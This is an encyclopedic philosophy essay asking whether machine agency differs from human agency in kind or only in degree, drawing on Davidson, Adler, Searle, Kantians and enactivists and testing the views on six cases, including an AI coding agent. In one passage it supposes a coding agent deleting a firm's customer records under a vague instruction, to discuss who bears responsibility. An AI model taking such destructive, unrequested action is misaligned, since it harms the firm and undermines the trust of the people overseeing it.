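# Is machine agency different in kind or only in degree?

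## Action, mere behaviour, and differences of kind and degree

In philosophy, an agent is a being or system that can act, and agency is the capacity to act. Adult humans are the undisputed examples. A stone that rolls downhill and breaks a fence is not an agent, because the rolling is something that happens to it. Many philosophers have held that agents differ in kind from everything else and that no machine is an agent. Others hold that agency comes in degrees, so some machines already have a little of it. The disagreement is partly about what an action is and partly about what it means for two things to differ in kind.

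Discussions of action usually start with two movements that look the same. A woman raises her arm to vote at a meeting. Later, her hand brushes a hot pan and the same arm jerks upward before she feels any pain. Her arm rises both times, but she raises it only at the meeting. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the arm's going up from the raising of it. Hornsby (1980), in *Arm Raising and Arm Rising*, started from the point that my arm's rising is necessary but not sufficient for my raising it, and asked whether a further condition would complete the account. The vote is an action, while the jerk is mere behaviour, which is any movement or output that is not an action, such as a sneeze or the click of a relay.

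Many philosophers look for the missing condition in the causes of the movement. On this view, an outside stimulus causes a reflex, while beliefs and desires cause an action. McGinn objects in *Action, Reaction, and Reflex* that this leaves out reactions, which fit neither description neatly. Ducking at a warning shout is perhaps an example, because a stimulus prompts the movement, yet the person seems to do more than when a doctor's tap makes their knee jerk. So some human behaviour is hard to classify even before we consider machines.

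### The standard conception of agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, in the widest sense, anything that causes a change is an agent, so acid is an agent when it acts on metal. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly, to mean the performance of intentional actions. This usage goes back to Aristotle and Hume, and Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave it its present form in the 1950s and 1960s.

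The standard conception of action consists of two claims. The first is that intentional action is basic, and we understand all other action in terms of it. Suppose someone comes home, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. She turned on the light intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally. Alerting him was still something she did, because it was the same event as an intentional action or resulted from one. The second claim is that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. In Davidson's early version, a reason pairs a desire with a belief. A woman who raises her arm at a meeting, for example, wants the motion to pass and believes that raising her arm counts as a vote for it. Many later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, add intentions as a distinct kind of mental state, since a settled plan guides conduct in ways that a mere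 wish does not. On the standard conception, then, an agent is a being that can act intentionally.

On the standard theory, which builds on Davidson's work, a movement is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions caused it in the right way. The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who intends to rid himself of a companion's weight by letting go of the rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens involuntarily. His mental state caused the movement he intended, yet he did not act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such deviant causal chains as the theory's most serious and persistent problem.

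The theory requires an agent to be organised so that its mental states cause the right events in the right way. The agent doesn't have to be biological, but it must have mental states, and philosophers don't agree on what a system needs in order to have them.

### AI agents, moral agents and moral patients

Engineers use the word "agent" more freely, for a model, now usually a language model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a task with software tools. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this to produce whole pages. To make an AI agent, developers add a second program that inserts into the text a description of the available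 tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line, and the format for requesting each. When the model outputs a request in that format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the program reaches a limit. Because the model only outputs text and the surrounding program changes files and sends messages, anyone who asks whether an AI agent acts has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model and the program together.

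Such systems have much more choice over means than over ends. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people still set most of the goals, as when a passenger names a driverless car's destination, and that the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

A moral agent is an agent whose conduct can be morally right or wrong and who may be held responsible for it. Moral responsibility requires more than causing harm in the way a storm causes a flood. An engineer who ignored the cracks in the dam is morally responsible for the flood, and other people may fairly blame her. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, even if, like a newborn baby, it is not a moral agent. Because the two notions are distinct, evidence that a machine acts is not by itself evidence that anyone can wrong it.

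### Six cases

Six systems cover most of the ground on which the two sides disagree.

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it has warmed. Almost nobody thinks that it acts. A chess program compares possible sequences of moves by scoring the positions they lead to, then plays the most promising move. It may be stronger than any human player, but it can do nothing outside the game. An AI coding agent is a language model with tools. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and revises its edit if a test fails.

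A rat can learn a route through a maze to food and find another when someone blocks the first. It is alive and presumably feels hunger, but it has no language. A two-year-old who wants juice asks for it and protests when it does not come. She clearly pursues goals, but she can give few reasons for what she does, and it would be unreasonable to hold her fully responsible for breaking a cup. An adult can state her reasons and also judge her own motives. She may, for instance, wish that she did not want another cigarette. Harry Frankfurt argued that this capacity to have desires about one's desires separates persons from other agents.

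The order is not a ranking. The coding agent produces fluent English, which the rat does not, but it runs on hardware that people maintain, whereas the rat finds its own food.

### Dichotomic and gradual conceptions

On a dichotomic conception, a system either is an agent or is not. On a gradual conception, agency comes in degrees, levels or several dimensions, so there are intermediate cases.

In *The AI-Stance* (2023), the philosophers Strasser and Wilby object that standard accounts of action presuppose a dichotomy between action and "mere behaviour", so that whatever a machine does counts as mere behaviour from the start. Every interaction with a machine is then treated as the use of a tool. Strasser and Wilby find this too coarse, because some artificial systems learn from experience, adapt their goals to it and respond to social cues, though they come nowhere near meeting the conditions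 for adult human agency. For these in-between systems they propose minimal agency, which has weaker conditions.

A defender of the dichotomy can accept every difference between a thermostat and a coding agent and still hold that neither of them acts, just as herrings and whales are very different though neither is a bird. But the complaint does put some pressure on the defender to explain what action requires that the coding agent lacks. Davidson's answer was a whole network of connected beliefs, and John Searle's was a biological mind.

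The phrase "in degree" is also ambiguous, with three possible meanings. First, agency might be a single quantity, like length, that each system has more or less of. Any two systems would then be comparable, and the rat might have more agency than the thermostat and less than the child.

Agency might instead come in ordered levels, like ranks in an army. A captain outranks a lieutenant, but not by any measurable amount. The lowest level of agency could be fixed responses, the next the learned pursuit of goals, and the highest reflection on one's goals.

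Or agency might vary along several dimensions. Each system then has a list of scores (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), its agency profile. One system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In many pairs, each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, so neither has more agency overall unless someone decides how to weigh the dimensions. Chai and Railton favour this approach. They grant a motion-sensitive light switch the barest minimum of agency, a fixed response to a stimulus, and describe more developed agents by seven capacities that include representation, planning, learning and autonomy. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, scores a system that recommends videos to maximise viewing time on eight dimensions. The recommender scores high on goal-directedness, which Crook defines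 as reliably bringing about particular states of affairs across varied contexts, but very low on embodiment and on reflection about its own goals. By his rough estimates, its pattern of scores differs from those of a bacterium, an industrial robot and a human being.

If agency is treated as a single quantity, there is no obvious room for differences in kind. There is room if it is treated as a series of levels, since each level may add a capacity that the one below lacks altogether, or as a profile, since a system may score zero on one of the dimensions.

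### Adler's kinds of difference

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler defined these terms in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), which compares human beings with other animals and also discusses machines. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. *Intellect* (Adler 2020), a reprint of his later restatement, gives the example of two runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. For example, a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, and finding more makes us surer of the difference without making it greater. Resemblances don't count against a difference in kind, since things that differ in kind may also differ in degree in many other respects.

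Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper on Adler's book, explains that some apparent differences in kind are large differences in degree with the intermediates missing. If every dog between the chihuahua and the Great Dane in size died out, the survivors might look like two kinds of animal, but their sizes would still differ only in degree.

Real differences in kind may be superficial or radical. A superficial one rests on a threshold in an underlying continuum. For example, ice bears a person's weight and liquid water does not, but both consist of the same molecules, which move more in the water, and the change happens at a critical temperature. Economos expresses this structure in logical notation. In simplified form, *x* has the all-or-nothing property *Q* and *y* lacks it because *x* has a graded property *P* to at least the threshold value *c* and *y* does not.

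*Q*(*x*) and not-*Q*(*y*), because *P*(*x*) ≥ *c* and *P*(*y*) < *c*

A radical difference in kind is one that no such threshold adequately explains. Adler's candidate was conceptual thought. A trained animal can recognise a triangle in front of it, but a person can also understand what triangles are like when none is in view. Adler argued that concepts cannot exist in a brain, because concepts are universal and everything material is particular. Economos replied that a person could use particular brain states to think of a universal, much as we use particular sounds to say a word. Adler hesitated to give any example from the rest of nature, because he expected someone to find an underlying difference in degree.

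Economos noted that Adler's scheme makes every object differ radically in kind from every other, if only because each has its own place in space and time, so Adler needs to restrict which properties count. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argued in November 1968 that, by Adler's definition, even the difference in kind between humans and other animals might be merely apparent, since one can imagine dolphins or surviving Neanderthals with the abilities of a bright four-year-old.

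The distinctions are still useful for machines, because they show that the dichotomic conception has a mild form and a strong one. On the mild form, the difference in kind is superficial. The adult is an agent and the coding agent is not, but a machine with enough additional memory, planning and learning would be one. This view conflicts with the gradual conception over whether there is a dividing line, but not over whether improvement could give a machine the kind of agency the adult has. On the strong form, the difference is radical, and no increase in what machines already have would make them agents.

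According to the reviewer, Adler staked his view on the prediction that nobody would build a machine able to converse with people as they converse with one another. The reviewer doubted that this test would settle anything, because people could always dispute whether a machine had passed, and a believer in immaterial souls could say that engineers had found the material conditions under which God supplies one. The first problem now arises in practice with language models. Chai and Railton say that these models generate fluent text in response to an open-ended array of prompts, but that they are trained in a way fundamentally unlike how people acquire language. It is hard to say which of these facts should decide whether a model passes Adler's test.

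### What depends on the answer

Responsibility is the most immediate issue. Suppose a coding agent deletes a firm's customer records while carrying out a vague instruction. If the system merely behaves, moral responsibility rests with the people who built it, installed it or gave the instruction. If it acts, some of the responsibility may belong to the system. Strasser and Wilby report that some commentators go further and infer full moral agency from the capacity to act intentionally. Strasser and Wilby also observe that blaming a computer seems senseless. Anyone who credits the coding agent with intentional action must therefore either accept that the agent can be blamed or explain why intentional action does not imply full moral agency.

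The answer also affects how people deal with machines, including whether people can do things together with machines or only use them. Crook thinks it is dangerous to overlook the agency of systems like the video recommender. Users do not recognise it as an agent because it has no body and does nothing unprompted, but it may work effectively against aims they hold on reflection. Someone who regards the recommender as a mere tool can accept the same danger and describe it as a fault in what its makers chose to maximise.

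Adler thought that moral status was also at stake. People kill animals for food but condemn killing human beings for food, and he connected humans' special status with the belief in a radical difference in kind. He claimed that a machine able to converse would make the moral side of human life an illusion. The reviewer found this extravagant and remarked that it would be worth reminding a machine of its duties if it responded to praise and blame as people do. Many philosophers would instead base moral standing on the capacity to suffer. On their view, the coding agent could be an agent without being a moral patient, and the rat is a moral patient whether or not it acts for reasons.

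## The case for a difference in kind based on reasons and language

Donald Davidson made the best-known argument that an agent needs a network of beliefs. In 1971 he explained what makes an event someone's action, and in 1982 he argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. Together, the two accounts form an argument with five premises, the first two of which belong to the standard conception of action.

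1. An event is someone's action only if they did it intentionally under some description.
2. Anyone who does something intentionally does it because of a desire and a belief that together give a reason for it.
3. Nothing can have a single belief or desire without having a great many others.
4. Nothing can have such a network without the concept of error, which means understanding that a belief can be false.
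5. Nothing can have the concept of error without sharing a language with someone else.

It follows that a creature without language never acts, however clever its behaviour.

### Actions, mistakes and reasons

The words "under some description" allow for unintentional actions, such as alerting a burglar by turning on a light. Davidson also imagined a naval officer who presses a button to call for tea but fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the ship is his action because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would have sunk in the same way, but he would not have acted.

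Davidson concluded that even a mistake is an action, because someone who makes a mistake is trying to do something else. On Davidson's account, saying that the coding agent deleted the customer records by mistake implies that it was doing something else on purpose, such as clearing out old files. If the agent does nothing on purpose, it made no mistake, and the deletion is like the torpedo that the wave set off.

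Doing something on purpose requires a desire and a belief, and these need support from other beliefs. Strasser and Wilby use the example of someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee. She wants coffee in her cup and believes that tilting the pot will put it there. If she didn't believe that coffee is a liquid, she would have no reason to expect it to flow, so her desire would not explain why she tilts the pot. She also needs to know what pouring is. If we keep removing beliefs like these, we can no longer say that she intends to pour coffee, although her arm might move in exactly the same way.

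Davidson thought that every belief depends on other beliefs, and he illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, fails to see it swerve up a maple, and barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe one without the other, but nothing about the dog seems to settle whether it believes both. It is also hard to see how the dog could think of the oak as a tree without some general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow or burn. Davidson gave no fixed list of these beliefs, but he thought that a creature with none of them could not have a belief about a tree.

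One reply is that the dog has a belief that English words don't fit. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson's method was always to ask how an interpreter would work out what someone believes. An interpreter's difficulty in identifying the dog's belief shows that the dog has none only if an interpreter could in principle identify every belief. Davidson (2004) accepted this in *Problems of Rationality* and held that anything we could not interpret would not be thought. Someone who takes beliefs to be brain states that exist whether or not anyone can put them into words has no reason to agree.

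Another reply is that people successfully predict what dogs will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Davidson answered that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict a missile's path by supposing it wanted to destroy an aircraft. The prediction would be right, but the desire would belong to the people who designed the missile. This answer is weaker for dogs, which nobody designed, and Davidson conceded that we often have no better way to explain what animals do.

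### Error and language

Davidson's premise about error is meant to answer a critic who grants that beliefs come in networks but credits the dog with a small one. Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. A loud bang could startle her even if she had no beliefs, but to be surprised by the empty pocket she has to recognise that her belief was false, and this is a belief about a belief. Davidson held that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must be open to surprises of this kind.

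Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate the point with male wasps that try to mate with a type of orchid because part of the flower resembles a female wasp. Murphy says that the wasp has no belief and just does what it does, though we might say it has made a mistake. A man in a similar situation, Murphy adds, could have a false belief about what was in front of him.

Davidson then argued that the concept of error comes from communication. When a child learns to say "table", it is unclear why the word counts as a response to the table instead of to the light reaching the child's eyes, since the light is there every time too. An adult watching the child resolves this by also responding to the table, where their two lines of response meet. Davidson called this triangulation. The adult also lets the child discover that how things seem to one observer can differ from how they are.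 Murphy imagines two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a wrong response. Davidson thought that only language completes this process, because two speakers who disagree must have the same claim in mind and understand that it may be false.

The weakest step in Davidson's argument is the claim that the concept of error can come only from communication. He admitted that he did not know how to show this and offered an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could not work out how far away things are, because that takes a second vantage point. But a solitary animal may get a second vantage point by moving closer and looking again. Davidson could reply that such an animal merely changes its response, without thinking that the earlier one was wrong. That may be true of many animals, but the analogy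 does not prove it is true of all of them.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that the phrase "concept of belief" changes meaning during the argument. She considers several readings and concludes that on each, evidence from developmental and comparative psychology makes at least one premise false. The premises are all true only if the meaning shifts between them, and then the conclusion does not follow. For example, if having the concept of belief means being able to reason about what other people believe, many children who already talk do not have it. Psychologists test this by moving a toy while another person is out of the room and asking the child where that person will look. Young children usually point to the toy's new location, but it would be strange to infer that they have no beliefs. If having the concept only means adjusting when the world turns out differently from what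 one expected, the children have it, but a rat that finds its usual route blocked may have it too.

### What makes the conclusion all-or-nothing

The all-or-nothing conclusion depends mainly on the premise that beliefs come in large networks, but the coffee example shows only that a belief needs some other beliefs, not how many. A rat might have a few dozen connected beliefs about routes, food and obstacles, while a child might have a few thousand and an adult far more. Someone can therefore accept that no belief exists alone and still hold that agency comes in degrees, with a larger network making more kinds of intentional action possible.

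Davidson needs the stronger claim that even the smallest possible network of beliefs includes general beliefs, a largely consistent logic and the concept of error. If that is the minimum, a creature cannot start with a few beliefs about food and gradually add the rest. Anyone who thinks a belief gets its identity from its place in a rational pattern has some reason to accept this claim. Others deny it. Strasser and Wilby cite researchers, including Elisabeth Pacherie, Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, who hold that a representation can have content without belonging to a rich network of beliefs and desires. Much of the motivation for this work is that infants appear to do things with other people before they could meet Davidson's conditions.

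Davidson did not think the boundary was perfectly sharp. He allowed for borderline cases in 1982, and in 1990 he wrote that thoughtfulness was a matter of degree in a developing child. Creatures on either side can still differ greatly, just as day differs from night although dusk belongs clearly to neither. Strasser and Wilby still object that the view implies a sudden leap from no thought to a complete system, while Davidson held that we only lack the words for what lies in between.

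### The Kantian version

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant place the important difference in self-government rather than belief. Christine Korsgaard, a leading contemporary Kantian, starts from the fact that people can notice what they are inclined to do and ask whether to do it. Suppose a man is tempted to borrow money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. He can ask whether his need for money is a good enough reason to make the promise. To answer, he has to consider a principle, such as making false promises whenever he needs money. Kant's test was whether the man could will that everyone act on that principle. On this view, someone acts in the full sense when they govern themselves by a principle they can endorse or reject.

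This is a stricter requirement than Davidson's. Both accounts require thoughts about one's own thoughts, but a person could know that her beliefs may be false without ever questioning her motives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two related proposals about which of a person's mental states stand for the person as an agent. David Velleman argues that people can disown almost any of their motives, so the motive that stands for the agent must be one that nobody can disown. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman proposes a person's long-term policies about which of her desires to treat as reasons. Alfred Mele objects that a person can still act on a motive she disowns. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing she did not want it has still acted, even if she falls short of governing herself.

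Given Mele's objection, self-government is more plausible as a condition for one kind of action than for all action. Korsgaard herself allows that other animals act, and thinks that instinct gives them principles they cannot question. The philosopher Jeff Sebo holds a similar position, which Facal (2026) summarises in the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Sebo reserves "rational agency" for beings that can assess themselves and revise their beliefs and desires in the light of reasons, and he recognises two simpler forms of agency. On either account, the rat may be an agent even though its agency differs in kind from an adult's.

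### The six cases

The thermostat fails both tests, and the adult passes both. The chess program is a less obvious case. Davidson thought we speak metaphorically when we say that a computer plays chess. A chess player has to want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and this requires some idea of rules, of games and of winning at other things. Her desire to win also competes with other desires and may fade if she keeps losing. The program calculates excellent moves, but it has nothing that competes with winning and no idea of any other game.

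Davidson accepted that animals like the rat learn and generalise, but he held that however much they do so, this does not show that they can distinguish what they believe from what is true. On his view, the rat has no beliefs and so performs no actions. Still, he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thought. The rat also fails the Kantian test, since nothing suggests that it can question its motives.

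The two-year-old probably fails as well. She asks for juice, but Davidson regarded a child's first words as preparation for language, because the child does not yet separate what she believes from what is true. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the view, since a child reaching for a cup seems to be acting on purpose, unlike when she sneezes. A defender can call her a borderline case, but then has to explain why the rat is not one too.

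### Whether a language model passes

The coding agent is the hardest of the six cases. It outputs reasons for its edits, and it can revise those reasons when someone objects or a test fails. If language and reasons separate agents from everything else, the coding agent may seem to be an agent, as the adult is.

Davidson considered whether fluent language is enough to show that a machine thinks in "Turing's Test" (1990). Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a computer and try to tell which is which. Davidson simplified the test so that the interrogator questions only one system and decides whether it thinks. He granted that if its replies are good English and fit together, thought must be responsible for them somewhere. But the thought may be the programmer's, because the programmer may have connected the words to the world and then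 given the machine only rules for connecting words with one another.

Davidson objected that the interrogator sees too little of the machine's behaviour. To find out whether the machine means anything by its words, the interrogator has to watch it respond to things they can both observe. Even this may not be enough, because meaning also depends on the past. A machine that outputs "That's a dog" whenever a dog appears may never have encountered a dog before, and Davidson saw no reason to think such a machine means anything by the sentence. He applied the same standard to a living body. If lightning struck a log in a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical copy of him, the copy would at first have no thoughts, because it would have no history with the things it appeared to talk about.

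None of this excludes machines in principle. Davidson said that he would not change his mind about a friend's thoughts if the friend turned out to be made of silicon. On his view, an artificial system could think if it had a broad enough set of beliefs and desires, had a suitable history, and physically resembled a person enough for people to interpret it. His view is therefore closer to the mild form of the dichotomic conception, on which a machine would be an agent if it had the right additional capacities.

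Language models have weakened one of his objections. He argued that a computer which stores the departure time of a flight from Turin does not know when the flight leaves, because it does not know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. A current language model can produce correct and connected statements about all of these. The objection from history still has force. Developers train a language model largely on text people have written, so a causal chain does lead from dogs to the model's use of "dog", but it passes through people's words. People also learn about many things only by reading, and someone who has never seen a squid can have beliefs about squid. But she has seen and touched many other things, whereas a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with anything the text describes. Training on photographs gives a model a more direct connection to some of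 these things.

By Davidson's criteria, the coding agent has a better claim to mean something by "this test fails" than by "dog". It reads and changes the same files as the programmer, and both can observe whether a test fails, which resembles the three-way interaction he described. When the agent outputs that its first diagnosis was wrong and tries another, the change also resembles the woman's surprise at her empty pocket. But programmers often write such sentences after a failed test, so a model could learn to produce them without any concept of error. Experiments could provide better evidence by showing that the correction affects what the system does later in many different situations, and that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its behaviour.

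At the Montreal symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that current language models are not agents in any meaningful sense. Facal reports her saying that these models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. Their behaviour can resemble an agent's without coming from the same capacities. She doubted that greater intelligence alone would produce agency, and was more worried that people would treat the systems as agents and trust them too much.

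Davidson would agree that resemblance in conversation is not enough, but it is less clear that he would deny the models beliefs because they are statistical systems. A person is also a physical object that works according to physical laws, and Davidson argued that someone who knew every detail of a machine's program might still not know whether it thinks. Hattiangadi's description of the models could therefore be correct without settling whether they think. To settle this in her favour, one would have to show that learning patterns from text cannot give a system the connected beliefs and the concept of error that Davidson required. The summary of her remarks gives no argument for that.

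A Kantian would ask whether the model can reject a principle and then act differently. A coding agent can output a criticism of a rule in its instructions, but the same model may defend the rule if someone words the request differently. An endorsement that changes so easily is not self-government. Another speaker in Montreal, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, pointed out that people assign AI systems their goals, while agents in the philosophical sense pursue their own ends. Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose ends also depend on biology and upbringing. This is a good point, but a Kantian can accept it, because the Kantian test is whether an agent can give up a principle it finds wanting, wherever the principle came from.

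## The case for a difference in kind based on life and consciousness

Davidson's test excludes the rat and probably the two-year-old, while a machine with fluent language might come close to passing it. Many people would expect the opposite, because the rat and the child are alive and presumably feel things. There are two arguments for treating these facts as decisive. John Searle argued that beliefs and intentions are biological phenomena, so a computer does not get them by running a program. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that an agent must sustain itself through its own activity, as even a bacterium does.

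### The Chinese Room

Searle's argument concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and an intention to open a window is about the window. A map is also about something, but only because people use it to find their way, so Searle called its intentionality derived. A thirsty woman's desire has intrinsic intentionality because it is about water whether or not anyone interprets it.

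In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters by shape in the rulebook and sends back the characters it lists. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He does everything a computer following the same rules would do, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The same reasoning applies to intentions. On Searle's view, running a program does not give the coding agent an intention about the file it repairs, so the repair is only behavior.

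The best-known reply is that Searle is one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do every step in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, doubt that the story is a good guide to systems as large as language models. They estimate that a person working 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years to do the arithmetic for one prompt by hand. Searle could say that more steps of the same kind add no meaning. But his argument relies on our confidence that nothing in the room understands, and it is harder to be confident about a process we cannot picture.

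Searle thought that brains produce intentionality much as plants carry out photosynthesis. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of thinking to think than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet. He accepted that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain would also have intentionality. In later work he tied intentionality to consciousness as well, holding that any unconscious belief must be able, in principle, to become conscious. The rat probably meets this condition, and a bacterium presumably does not. However, Searle never identified the causal powers that produce intentionality, so nobody can check whether a particular machine has them.

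### Multiple realisation

Many philosophers reply that different materials or mechanisms can produce the same capacity, an idea called multiple realisation. Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1960s that octopuses feel pain although their brains are very unlike ours, so pain cannot be one particular state of the human brain. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it leads to. On their view, a silicon system with states that have the right causes and effects would have a mind.

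Barandiaran and Almendros do not accept this account of agency, but they explain how language models could qualify as agents under it. Someone who reads a rain forecast and takes an umbrella draws an inference from what she knows about the world. A language model, which like her has only read about the rain, can draw the same inference. It cannot pick up an umbrella, but it could send a signal that closes a car's roof window.

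Searle could accept that minds might run on other materials and still deny that the right program is enough. A pump may be steel or muscle, but a computer model of a pump moves no blood. Functionalists think understanding is more like addition, because a computer that simulates adding really does add. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle by imagining chips replacing a person's brain cells one by one, each passing on the same signals as the cell it replaced. The person would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view she might eventually stop meaning anything by her words. Searle accepted that this was possible. Many people find it hard to believe, but even if they are right, the example involves a cell-by-cell copy of a brain's organisation. A language model is not such a copy, so someone could grant that the person with chips still thinks and deny that the model does.

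### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues leave beliefs and consciousness out of their definition of agency. They start from definitions used in AI, such as a textbook's statement that an agent perceives through sensors and acts through effectors. These definitions take perceiving and acting for granted, so they can't be used to determine whether a system acts at all. In all of them, an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. Barandiaran and colleagues derive three conditions from this, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

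Individuality means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell doesn't need an observer because it produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

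Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does, because it changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and still flies where it wants to go. It also need not have the greater influence at every moment. A woman who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way on the way down as a woman who falls off it, but the diver changed the conditions of her interaction earlier. Barandiaran and colleagues express this idea in three equations.

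d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

Here *S* is the agent's state, *E* is the environment's state, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each affect how the other changes. The third is asymmetrical because the agent changes *p*, some of the conditions in *Q*, during some period *T*. The diver's leap, for example, replaces firm ground with free fall.

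Normativity means that a system's activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Neither does a tremor caused by Parkinson's disease, which comes from the person's own body but is not an attempt to do anything. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
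|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These judgments about agency apply to particular interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent when she picks up a cup, and the kitten is one when it crawls towards its mother.

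### Why the norms have to be the system's own

A bacterium swims towards sugar. Sugar is good for the bacterium, whatever an observer wants, because the bacterium's chemistry would run down without food. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) shows how such a standard of what is good for a system could arise in a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells.

A → B + W

B → C + M

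C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that forms the membrane. Each round uses one A and makes two, so the reactions keep themselves going as long as food arrives. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than new molecules can repair it. If food crosses the membrane too slowly, the reactions run down, and if it crosses too fast, the cell bursts. These rates can therefore be right or wrong for the protocell whether or not anyone observes it.

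To be an agent, a system must also adjust its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to keep it going. A tornado sustains its own shape for a while, but it cannot adjust to last longer when the weather changes. A thermostat adjusts the temperature of a room, but this does not help to keep the thermostat going. If the room stays at 15 degrees, the thermostat has failed only by the standard of the people who wanted the room warmer.

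People sometimes act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate this because they don't limit norms to biological needs, and a system may also maintain its habits or the coherence of its behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros describe people as networks of habits and give the example of a philosopher who struggles to write a sentence correctly because doing so is part of who she is. A hunger striker might likewise sustain her political identity at the expense of her body. But if maintaining a pattern of behaviour is enough for agency, it is less obvious why a machine could not be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, holding that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they encourage work on robots that would sustain their own patterns of behaviour. Multiple realisation is no objection to their view, because they require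 a kind of organisation that materials other than living cells might have.

Their view belongs to the enactive tradition, which explains minds through an organism's activity in its environment. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how this tradition defines value and normativity. A "norm" could be what a system needs in order to continue, or what matters to it. A plant needs water even if nothing matters to it. If norms are only needs, it is fair to ask why meeting them should turn movement into purposeful action. If something must matter to the agent, consciousness may be necessary after all, and a bacterium would then be a doubtful example.

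### What language models are instead

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity and partly fail interactional asymmetry. People build and maintain a language model, and nothing the model outputs helps to produce it. It is hard even to say what the individual would be, because the input changes with every prompt, the model itself is a fixed set of operations, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is running.

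The model's standard of success also comes from outside. Developers adjust its parameters to reduce a measure of error they chose, and the model does not need a low error to keep existing. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros note that models fail to notice their mistakes until someone prompts them to check. This is less true now, since coding agents often correct themselves after a failed test without being prompted by the user. That change does not weaken the argument about existence, because a failed test puts nothing in the agent at risk.

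It is less clear whether a model has interactional asymmetry. On its own, a model only responds to prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. They grant that a model has more control over what happens next when software lets it write plans and read them back, as an AI agent does.

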